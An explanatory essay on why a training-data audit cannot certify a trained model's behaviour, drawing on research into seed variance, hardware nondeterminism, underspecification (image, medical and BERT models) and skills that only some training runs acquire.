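# Why auditing training data cannot by itself certify what a trained model will do

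## What a training data audit examines and what a certificate promises

Training data is the collection of text, images or other examples from which a machine-learning model learns. In a data audit, an auditor checks where this material came from, what it contains, how annotators labelled it and which licences apply, but does not examine the trained model. Certification is a formal assurance, based on stated evidence, that a particular model meets a stated requirement, such as declining requests for help with weapons or approving loans at similar rates for men and women.

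Regulators, customers and safety researchers often hope that a data audit can supply the evidence for a certificate. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) describes a common assumption in AI governance that disclosing what went into a dataset will let outsiders hold developers to account. The hope has some basis, since a model is unlikely to reproduce a fact or a language that was absent from its training data. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur accept that training data can point to likely harms, but they conclude that, because of how training works, an auditor often cannot characterize a system's behaviour from its data alone.

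### How data becomes a model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Before training, software fills the weights with random values, and the output is noise. Training then repeats one cycle. The software draws a batch of examples and the network computes a prediction for each. In a language model the prediction is a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A loss function condenses the gap between predictions and correct answers into a single number. The gradient of that number gives the direction in which each weight should move to reduce it, and the software moves every weight a small step that way:

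θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · ∇L(θ(t), B(t))

Here θ(t) stands for the weights after t updates, B(t) for the batch, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Practical optimizers also use earlier gradients to adjust the step, but the gradient still depends on both the current weights and the batch. The same paragraph therefore changes two networks' weights differently if those weights differ when the networks train on it. A training run is one complete execution of this process, and a checkpoint is the set of weights saved at any point during the run.

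The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, publishes unusually full records of its Olmo language models, which give an idea of the scale of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 32 billion. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the smaller model trained on 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. It processed them in batches of about 4 million tokens, which makes well over a million updates. After that, it trained on another 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and question answering, and then on 50 billion that included many long documents.

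A pretrained model continues text and does little else. Post-training turns it into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller dataset), in which the model learns from example instructions and responses. Preference training comes next. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes a method in which people rank alternative answers, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. A program can also replace the human judge. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed post-training runs, distinguishes preference tuning, which uses a learned judge, from reinforcement learning against a unit test or an exact-match check. In reinforcement learning the model trains on answers it generates during the run, so an auditor cannot read them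 in advance.

### What shapes the result besides the data

The developer chooses an architecture (the number, size and type of the network's layers) and sets hyperparameters such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of updates. For supervised fine-tuning of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates in parallel, then evaluated, merged and confirmed checkpoints. An audit of the fine-tuning data would have given the same result for all four runs. In reinforcement learning, the reward matters as much. Verma reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

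Chance enters training through the random seed, the number from which a computer generates apparently random values. The seed usually fixes the starting weights and the order in which examples arrive. Ai2 released one late stage of its earlier OLMo 2 model in versions with three different seeds, which *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) uses as runs with the same data in a different order. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the seed between fine-tuning runs, keeping the corpus, hyperparameters and number of steps the same. The scores spread about twice as widely as the error bar that researchers usually quote, which accounts only for the finite number of test questions.

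A team can also vary these random influences one at a time. *The FID Lottery* (2026) does so for image generators, using a score that measures how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones. The score's standard deviation across runs was 0.438 when all the random influences varied, 0.294 when only the starting weights did and 0.221 when only the data order did. The remaining variation came from noise that this type of model adds during training. These effects are small, one or two per cent of the score, but when only the data order varied, most runs scored nearly the same and a few scored much worse.

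Identical seeds do not guarantee identical models either. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most training arithmetic, add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order can change from run to run. This variation, called hardware nondeterminism, produces tiny differences that carry into later updates.

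In an extreme case from *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained a reinforcement-learning system to allocate an investment portfolio, using the same configuration, seed and device each time. The starting weights were identical to the last bit, but returns on test data, relative to a benchmark, ranged from −83.1% to +306.7%. That range was 70% as wide as the one across 100 different seeds. Investment returns exaggerate the divergence, since nearly identical portfolios can earn very different amounts. The researchers could remove the divergence by forcing a fixed order of arithmetic, though this slowed computation. Engineers can often get identical results on one platform this way, but *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that the guarantee generally lapses with a different type of GPU or a new version of the software.

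How much any of this matters depends on what one measures. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five small language models that differed in both starting weights and data order had final losses with a standard deviation of only 0.008, and varying one factor alone gave nearly the same figure. Yet *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports benchmark accuracies that varied greatly among models of 1.3 billion weights, even when only the starting weights changed. Both findings can hold because loss is an average over a vast amount of ordinary text, so two models can match on it and still differ on a narrow skill or a rare kind of request, which are the cases certificates usually concern. Researchers call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on its test but behave differently elsewhere.

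### What auditors look for in the data

Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, sorts audits partly by the auditor's access. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access adds things such as the weights and source code. "Outside-the-box" access covers the surrounding context, including training data. A data audit uses only the part of outside-the-box access that concerns data.

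An audit of training data usually starts with provenance. According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), a proper record lists the sources of each part of the corpus, the collection method, the licences, the rules for filtering and removing duplicates, and the dataset versions used in training. A data recipe is the corpus plus the choices about how to filter, deduplicate and mix it. The same paper also asks for a training configuration detailed enough to reproduce the run, which goes beyond the data. Current practice falls well short of these proposals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that underlies much language-model training, does not filter for copyright, personal information or quality.

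Licence audits run into the same gaps. Nierbeck and Goodyear (2026) write in *Tiny model, full provenance* that licensing information for training corpora is often missing, wrong or impossible to verify. A strict audit is possible for those willing to discard material. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, included existing task datasets only if an earlier manual audit had found an open licence, the original sources were in the public domain and no model had generated the text.

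Audits for personal data and harmful content examine the text itself. *LLM Harms* (2025) cites audits that put sexually explicit material at about 1% of the tokens in general-purpose datasets. In a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, that would be 59 billion, far more than people can read, so auditors must rely on automatic classifiers and samples. Audits of representativeness examine whose language and experience the corpus contains. Large crawls lean heavily towards English, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes how filtering can add further bias. One common method keeps text to which a small model assigns high probability, so if that model was trained on Wikipedia, the method favours prose like Wikipedia's. Audits of label quality apply where someone has attached an answer to an example, such as a diagnosis to a scan or a preference to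 a pair of chatbot replies. The auditor can relabel a sample and count the disagreements.

*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "training-data auditing" in a different sense, to mean statistical tests on a model that estimate whether its developer trained it on particular books or medical records. These tests examine the model to learn about the data, which is the reverse of a data audit.

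Cen and Alur still see uses for data audits. Inspection encourages careful collection and cleaning, and it can confirm what a developer tells customers, such as the period the data covers. Such claims concern the dataset or the company's conduct, so the dataset and its records are the right evidence for them.

### The logic of a certificate that rests on data

Evidence for a claim about a model's behaviour has to cover more than the dataset. Cen and Alur define compliance as a condition g(f) ≤ 0, where f is the trained model and g measures how far it exceeds what the rule allows. For example, g could be the worst harm in any of the model's outputs minus the permitted maximum. Because g takes a model as its input, an auditor who has only a dataset cannot compute it, and must argue that the condition holds for every model that training on that dataset could have produced.

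Let D be the dataset and P the set of training procedures that the certificate permits. Each procedure p in P fixes everything else: architecture, hyperparameters, seed, data order, reward, hardware. Write M(p, D) for the model that procedure p produces from D. A certificate that rests on D alone is sound only if

for every p in P, the model M(p, D) meets the requirement.

A single permitted training procedure that yields a failing model is enough to invalidate the certificate. If the auditor has verified only some features of the dataset D, for instance that it contains no personal data and that its labels are correct, the requirement must also hold for every model that a permitted procedure can produce from any other dataset with those features.

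A regulator could narrow P, even to a single procedure with a specified seed, code and processor. Only one model is then possible, but the certificate depends on evidence about the training process, and nobody knows how the model behaves until somebody trains it and then tests it or proves something about it. Formal work on certificates makes this dependence explicit. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a proof that a developer followed the stated training procedure has to count the training randomness as part of the data. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) computes bounds on all the weights that training could reach when an adversary may alter the dataset within set limits. The certificate holds if every model inside those bounds classifies a given test input correctly. It covers many datasets at once, but it takes the starting weights and the training algorithm as given.

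A small example shows how the condition fails even with faultless data. Suppose D consists of 1,000 photographs of vehicles, some of them ambulances. Every ambulance is white and has a light bar on its roof, and no other vehicle has either feature. The photographs are properly licensed, show no faces and carry correct labels. One training run produces a classifier that labels white vehicles as ambulances, and another produces a classifier that labels vehicles with light bars as ambulances. Both score 100% on the training photographs and would score 100% on further photographs of the same sort. Only the second would recognize a red ambulance with a light bar, so only the second meets a requirement to recognize ambulances of any colour, even though both were trained on D.

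An auditor might notice that every ambulance is white and ask for pictures of red ones. Adding them would help, because the colour rule would no longer fit the data. Other rules could still fit, such as one based on the lettering on the doors. The audit can reveal an ambiguity that somebody thinks to look for, but it cannot show which rule the model learned in a given training run.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, created this situation in an experiment with simple shapes. In their training images, colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on images that mixed the cues. Accuracy for colour was near 100% in all three architectures. In two of the three, accuracy for every other cue fell to about 33%, which is chance level with three labels. The results changed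 little across ten repetitions with different starting weights.

These networks preferred colour almost every time, so training does not always resolve an ambiguity in the data at random. But the dataset gave no indication that they would prefer colour, since all the cues predicted the label equally well. Scimeca and colleagues discovered the preference by training networks and testing them. In other cases, networks differ from one another. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes models trained on bracket sequences that fitted two rules. The models differed on new sequences where the rules disagree, on which a score of 100% indicates one rule and a score of 0% the other.

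A weaker, probabilistic certificate allows some failures. If a share q of the runs that the permitted procedures produce from D have the required property, the audit supports at most the claim that a new run will have it with probability q. For example, if 30 in 100 runs on the ambulance photographs learn the light-bar rule, a buyer who knows only the dataset and this figure should put the chance of a satisfactory classifier at 30%. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish findings about one model from findings about the procedure that made it. To study the procedure, they trained the language model BERT 25 times, with different starting weights and data order, and averaged results over the runs. If each run counts as 1 when it has the property and 0 otherwise, that average estimates q.

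The estimate requires many trained models. If all 25 runs had passed some test, the failure rate could still be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of runs fail, an auditor would need 299 runs without a failure. *Contract-Explicit Evaluation* (Lu, Zhu and Li, 2026) gives an example from software that extracts relationships from documents, where 44 training runs and three flagged instances gave an upper bound of 14.6%. These figures hold only if the new run comes from the same distribution as the old ones. That condition fails if a developer changes the learning rate, or trains four models and keeps the best.

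The exercise is too expensive for large models. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of their 32-billion-weight model at $2.75 million, so 299 runs would cost about $820 million. Testing only the model the developer means to release costs far less and gives direct evidence about that model, but it is not a data audit.

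## Image, medical and language models that pass the same test and differ in use

Before releasing a model, developers usually test it on examples set aside at random from the same collection as the training data. This held-out test estimates how often the model will err on further data of the same kind. Several training runs can produce models with the same score, and developers commonly treat them as interchangeable. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained sets of such models for image recognition, medicine and language, and found that they often behaved differently on other kinds of input. Their paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the term "underspecification" its current meaning in the field.

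In the formal definition of underspecification, F is the set of models a pipeline could represent, and F* is the subset with close to the lowest achievable error on data like the training data. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*.

Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure, in which the wrong rule scores best on the data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a classifier for skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. A model needs the ink to get the best score on such data, so we would expect every run to use it, and an auditor looking through the photographs might well notice the ink. When a pipeline is underspecified, a model with the right rule would score just as well as the others, but nothing in training favours it, so two runs on the same data can fail in different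 ways.

### Two epidemic forecasts from the same case counts

D'Amour and colleagues introduce the problem with a standard model of an epidemic, which has only two adjustable numbers. It divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R):

dS/dt = −β · (I/N) · S

dI/dt = β · (I/N) · S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The task is to estimate β and D from the daily number of infections early in the outbreak, then forecast the rest. The researchers generated the data from these same equations, so the form of the model was exactly right and only β and D were unknown.

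Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so S is nearly equal to N. The second equation then simplifies to

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) · I

Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate that difference from the early counts, but not β or D separately. Suppose the counts imply growth of 0.2 per day, so infections double about every three and a half days. An infectious period of 10 days with β = 0.3 fits these counts, since 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and so does an infectious period of one day with β = 1.2, since 1.2 − 1 = 0.2.

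The forecasts diverge once the susceptible population starts to shrink. Infections peak when each infected person passes the disease to exactly one other, which happens when S/N falls to 1/(βD). With the 10-day period, this happens when only a third of the population is still susceptible, and about 30% of people are infected at once, or 300,000 in a city of a million. With the one-day period, it happens when 83% are still susceptible, and the peak is about 1.5%, or 15,000 people in the same city.

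D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, starting from different guesses for D. The starting guess determined which matching pair the procedure found, and the predicted peaks could differ by orders of magnitude. An auditor could verify every case count and still not know which forecast to trust. Epidemiologists choose between the forecasts using other evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet.

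Equally simple models built from real data can also pass the same test and differ in use. Genetic risk scores add up the effects of many genetic variants, some of which nearly always occur together, so researchers keep one variant from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for predicting eye pressure, each with a different choice of variants. The scores performed about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their performance varied far more on participants classed as non-British. A score's rank in one group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other (0.135).

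### Stress tests on image classifiers

A neural network has too many weights for anyone to work out F* by hand, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled it. They trained the same pipeline many times, usually changing only the random seed, and confirmed that the models had nearly equal held-out scores. Then they applied stress tests, which measure behaviour that the held-out test does not. A stress test might score subgroups separately, use images from a new source, or change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes.

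A wide spread of stress-test scores suggests underspecification, but it has other possible explanations. The models with the best held-out scores might also do best on the stress test, in which case a developer could pick those. Small stress tests also produce some spread by chance. The researchers therefore checked how well held-out scores predicted stress-test scores, and whether the models differed by more than chance would produce.

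For image recognition, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on held-out photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. When the same test photographs were heavily pixelated, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. When they were brightened, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the spread depended heavily on the stress test. Accuracy on the original photographs did not reliably predict accuracy on the damaged ones.

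More data did not remove the effect. The researchers fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network that had already trained on 300 million images. Their accuracy on the standard test averaged 86.2% with a standard deviation of 0.09 points, but on low-contrast images the standard deviation was 1.9 points.

Less artificial changes had smaller effects. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the standard deviation was 0.2 points for the ResNet-50 models and 0.5 for the larger ones. Pairs of ResNet-50 models still gave different answers for 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ImageNet images showing the same classes of object. Part of that increase is unsurprising, since the models were right only 26% of the time on ObjectNet and two models that are both wrong can give different answers.

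### Medical models

The medical experiments were smaller. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights at that stage. They then tried the copies on a type of camera absent from the training data. The models' ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. There were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test that allowed for this found the difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Two of the models also gave probabilities that were equally trustworthy for the four familiar cameras but clearly not for the new one.

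The evidence from dermatology is weaker. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier had similar overall accuracy, but their accuracy varied more within some skin types. The variation was probably not noise for one skin type (p = 0.03), but it could easily have been noise for another that looked just as suspicious (p = 0.29). With several groups compared, one result at p = 0.03 is only weak evidence, and the paper calls these findings exploratory.

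A third medical model predicted acute kidney injury from the hospital records of 703,782 US patients. Doctors order routine blood panels in the morning and extra tests for patients who worry them, so a model can predict injury partly from the timing of tests rather than the patient's physical condition. The researchers trained 15 versions, using five seeds for each of three network designs. On the standard test, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a scale that combines missed cases and false alarms. When the researchers shifted the time of day in the records and removed less relevant blood tests, the scores fell and spread out. For two versions that differed only in seed, these alterations changed decisions at different rates and mostly for different patients or times. A version trained without time-of-day information did just as well on the standard test.

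D'Amour and Heller's plain-language summary, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021), connects these results to external validation, the established medical practice of testing a predictor on patients from outside the original study. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to establish that one medical-imaging model outperforms another.

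### One hundred copies of BERT

The language experiments used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers widely fine-tuned for particular tasks. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times, giving 100 models per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The models' ratings correlated closely with people's (0.87 to 0.90).

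The stress test compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a man or a woman. For each profession, the researchers measured how much closer a model rated the woman's sentence than the man's, then how strongly these gaps correlated with the actual share of women in the job. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. It had little relationship to accuracy on the main task, so a developer could have chosen a model with weaker gender associations and lost almost no accuracy. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the correlation.

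An earlier experiment produced an even wider spread. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT from the same pretrained weights, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. The models learned from the MNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, as "She turned to him" follows from "Finally she turned back to him."

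On held-out MNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They even agreed on most individual answers, with all 100 getting the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test built to catch shortcuts. In MNLI, when all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, the first usually implies the second. A model can therefore do well by checking for shared words and ignoring their order. HANS includes sentence pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same.

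Accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on the HANS examples in which word overlap is misleading, and from 0% to 66% on the subset that swap subject and object. Guessing would score 50%, but the best models were not guessing, because every model was right at least 93% of the time on the matching examples where the second sentence does follow. The better models had partly learned to use word order, which the worst had hardly learned to do.

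The differences also appear in the models' weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up study in which Juneja and colleagues divided the same 100 models into those that did relatively well on the word-overlap sentences and those that failed. The two groups occupied separate basins, which are regions of weight space with low loss, separated by areas of higher loss. Training had reached two distinct solutions that could not be told apart by MNLI score.

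Scores varied less on HANS's two other kinds of misleading sentence. All the models did badly on these, with top scores of 14% and 24%, because training on the MNLI data led every run to make much the same mistake.

### Why variation can be negligible on familiar data

In reply to these results, Jordan (2023) argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* that most of the variation between standard training runs is an artefact of finite test sets, and that the models perform almost equally well on new data like the training data.

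Jordan's main experiment trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny labelled pictures. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and some runs exceeded 95%. To check whether the best runs would also do better on other pictures, Jordan split the test set into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures would have a standard deviation of about 0.03 points, compared with 0.15 on the actual test. If so, trying many random seeds and keeping the best run does little to improve accuracy on new pictures.

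The explanation is that the runs made their errors almost independently. One test picture, for example, was classified correctly by 36.2% of runs and another by 60.7%. If the two outcomes were unrelated, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and in fact 21.83% did. Over a large number of pictures, a run's bad luck on some is offset by good luck on others. Jordan proves the general relationship:

Var(err) = the average of Cov(e(x₁), e(x₂)) over pairs of inputs

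Here err is a run's true error rate, and e(x) is 1 if the run gets input x wrong and 0 otherwise. The covariance measures whether errors on two inputs tend to occur in the same runs. If they do not, the covariance is zero and all runs have the same true error rate.

The formula also shows how Jordan and McCoy's team can both be right. The swapped sentences in HANS share a structure, so a run that ignores word order gets nearly all of them wrong. The covariance is therefore high, and so is the spread between runs. But if such sentences made up one input in 10,000 of ordinary text, raising accuracy on them from 0% to 66% would change the overall score by less than 0.01 percentage points.

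Jordan's own results include this exception. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points for photographs like the training data, 0.257 for sketches of the same kinds of object, and about 0.18 for two other sets of unfamiliar images. Jordan leaves the cause of the increase open. These differences are real but far smaller than those in HANS, so unfamiliar data does not always produce large disagreement. Unstable training is a second exception. When Jordan fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on a small dataset, the estimated standard deviation was 2.08 points, ten times that of the smaller version.

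Jordan's result therefore supports a limited certificate. If a pipeline trains stably and the requirement concerns average accuracy on data like the training data, testing a few runs can reveal a good deal about the next one. The result does not cover individual decisions. After long training, two CIFAR-10 networks with different seeds disagreed on about 5.2% of test pictures. Pairs with identical seeds disagreed on 5.1% when a single starting weight in one network was multiplied by 1.001. Although average accuracy was stable, a tiny change to one weight could change the answer for a particular picture.

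### Training models to disagree

Changing the random seed can miss ambiguities in the data because most runs may learn the same easy rule, just as Scimeca and colleagues' networks tended to rely on colour. D'Amour and colleagues accept that their method, which changes little besides the seed, underestimates the problem. Other researchers have trained groups of models explicitly to fit the data in different ways.

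Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained networks on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In the training data, each picture alone was enough to determine the label. Ordinary networks used only the handwritten digit. They scored nearly 100% on new collages where the digit indicated the label and about 50%, which is chance, where one of the other pictures did instead. Retraining with new random seeds would have wrongly suggested that the data allowed only one solution.

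The researchers then trained several networks together and added a penalty when two of them responded to the same changes in the image. This penalty alone produced networks that relied on a few scattered pixels, so the researchers added a second penalty for sensitivity to changes that do not occur in natural images. With eight networks and some further fine-tuning, the best network for each picture type reached 91% on house numbers, 81% on clothing and 67% on vehicles, close to what networks achieved when trained directly on each type. Networks could have learned any of these rules from the original training data.

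Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one network with several output layers, called heads. Each head must fit the labelled training data, while a penalty pushes the heads to give statistically independent answers on unlabelled data from where the model will be used. If the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, one head may learn to recognize the animal and another the background. One labelled photograph of a cow on sand then shows which head to keep. In tests where a misleading feature matched the label perfectly, this method did better with four labelled examples than two fine-tuning methods with 128.

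An auditor could use either method to find out what a dataset leaves undecided, but both require training models, and choosing among those models takes further information. In Teney and colleagues' study of tissue images from several hospitals, accuracy at the original hospitals did not indicate which model would detect tumours best at a new one. Labels for about 1% of the new hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, would have been enough to rank the models almost perfectly.

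### Later work on newer models

ResNet-50 and BERT are now old and small, so current language models may not vary as much. Some later evidence is reassuring. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 pretraining runs of text-generating models with between 14 million and 410 million weights, and finds that training followed a highly consistent course across seeds, apart from a few outlying runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how much models with different seeds disagree about the next token. After an early period of divergence, larger models grew more alike again, while the smallest never did. Models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, which fits the pattern of stable averages and less stable details.

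Models with similar pretraining scores can still generalize differently after fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models of a modern design on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Only the random seed varied, and the final losses all fell within a 5% band. The researchers then fine-tuned every model to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples that never mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere. On new examples that did mix them, the models' best accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Low pretraining loss did little to identify the models that generalized best. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, two were among the 15 best at generalizing, about as many as a random choice would give.

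Yang and Park traced the difference to the internal map that each model had formed of the cities during pretraining. When they trained a poor model to copy a good model's internal map, it generalized better after fine-tuning, but copying the good model's outputs did not help. The task is artificial, but copying internal representations also worked in two of the *PolyPythias* model sizes. Researchers have also run recent experiments on skills that only some runs acquire, and on differences in which requests safety-trained models refuse.

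## Skills that some training runs acquire and others do not

For some skills, a training run either acquires the skill or fails almost completely, so hardly any runs score near the average. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of copies of small language models to measure how often each outcome occurs.

### Two clusters of scores on long addition

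Zhao and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make the task feasible, the examples marked each digit's position and gave the answer starting with the units digit. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. For each model size, they used 200 random seeds and trained until the models had converged on the shorter sums.

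The smallest models all failed on 40-digit numbers. At many larger sizes the scores were bimodal, with one high cluster, one low cluster and few models in between.

Averaging scores across runs hides this pattern. Suppose 40% of runs at one model size score 90% and the rest score zero. The average is 36%, which no run achieved, and the most common score is zero. If 60% of runs succeed at a slightly larger size, the average rises only to 54%, but the most common score jumps to 90%. Someone who trained one model at each size could see a sudden breakthrough, although the chance of success had grown only modestly. In Zhao and colleagues' addition models, the most common score similarly jumped at a certain size, while the average and the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually.

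Researchers have long argued about such jumps, which they call emergent capabilities. Some believe that a skill becomes learnable at a particular model size. Others blame all-or-nothing scoring, since a model that gets each digit right slightly more often can go abruptly from failing to passing. To test the second explanation, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure:

error(f, X) = the average, over examples x in X, of the largest loss that model f has on any token of x

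This error changes smoothly as a model's predictions improve, but the scores still formed two clusters, so the scoring rule cannot fully explain the clustering.

No addition model with fewer than three layers, or with only one attention head (a component described below) per layer, did well on the longer numbers. Successful runs appeared abruptly at this minimum size, but most runs succeeded only at considerably larger sizes. A developer who trains one model and sees it fail therefore cannot conclude that models of that size are incapable of the skill, because the next run on the same data might succeed.

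Larger models were not always more likely to succeed, either. In a second task, models learned to count from one number to another, and the researchers tested them on sequences twice as long as any in training. As the networks became wider, average accuracy fell and then recovered. The successful runs kept improving with width, but fewer runs succeeded at intermediate widths.

### Relearning multiple choice in Qwen2.5

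For a larger language model, Zhao and colleagues used a method that takes less compute than repeated pretraining. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a published model with half a billion weights, and reset only its final attention layer and its output layer to random values. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of web news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, using 80 different random resets for each mixture.

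When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 models scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into two clusters, one still near zero and the other at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so the higher-scoring models had mostly just relearned to answer with one of the options, though some had also recovered a little knowledge of the subjects.

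A data audit can measure the proportion of MMLU questions, which clearly affected the odds that a model would fail. At 10%, however, an audit could not have shown which of the 80 models would fail. Ordinary training records would not have helped much either, because the distribution of training loss across the seeds had a single smooth peak.

The experiment measures how much chance affects relearning a skill on top of lower layers that all the models shared, not how much complete pretraining runs would differ. A larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, consistently reached the guessing level or better with the 10% mixture, which suggests that size makes the outcome more reliable. But it also made five passes over the data, while the smaller model made two, so size was not the only difference.

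### How the data changes the odds

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) had earlier studied a different kind of clustering, in which the two groups learn different rules. Their models turned statements into questions. The correct question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both this rule and the correct one gave the right answer on the training questions.

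The models also practised copying statements, which could have a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing". Such statements encourage a model to track grammatical structure. When the copied statements had no such clauses, none of the 50 seeds learned the correct rule. When every copied statement had one, most seeds favoured the correct rule. With a mix of both kinds of statement, the runs that stabilised clustered at 0% or 100% on new questions. Other runs swung between the two rules during training, so their result depended partly on when training stopped. Every model scored 100% on familiar questions.

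For this task, an auditor who knew about the earlier runs could predict confidently from data without the embedded clauses, but could give only odds for a mixture. Those odds came from training many models and might change with a different architecture. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the task with 80 seeds, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero. The extra layers made each model apply a rule more consistently but widened the gap between the best and worst runs.

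### Evidence from complete pretraining runs

Small arithmetic and grammar models might be unusually erratic, and the Qwen2.5 models shared most of their training. The 50 complete pretraining runs in *PolyPythias*, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes, allow a more realistic test. All the models trained on the Pile, about 300 billion tokens of mostly English text, shuffled and grouped differently for each seed. Each run has 154 saved checkpoints, so researchers can see when a model acquired a skill.

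Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used these checkpoints to study several elementary skills. In one test, a model received a sequence of numbers, followed by the same sequence without its last number, and had to supply the missing number. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. The others learned it suddenly, at a point in training that varied with the seed. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned it with all ten seeds.

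That success was on a single prompt. When the researchers tried several prompts of the same kind, only seven of the ten largest models got them all right. A skill can therefore look universal on one example even though some runs fail on others. Most models with around 124 million weights lacked another skill, which was completing a sentence with the right one of two names mentioned earlier.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the sudden improvements to attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the text. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes. To continue a repeated sequence, a head has to put most of its weight on a few relevant tokens, which is called a sparse attention pattern. The relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly before a model could do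 the task, but had concentrated it on a few tokens at the first checkpoint that succeeded.

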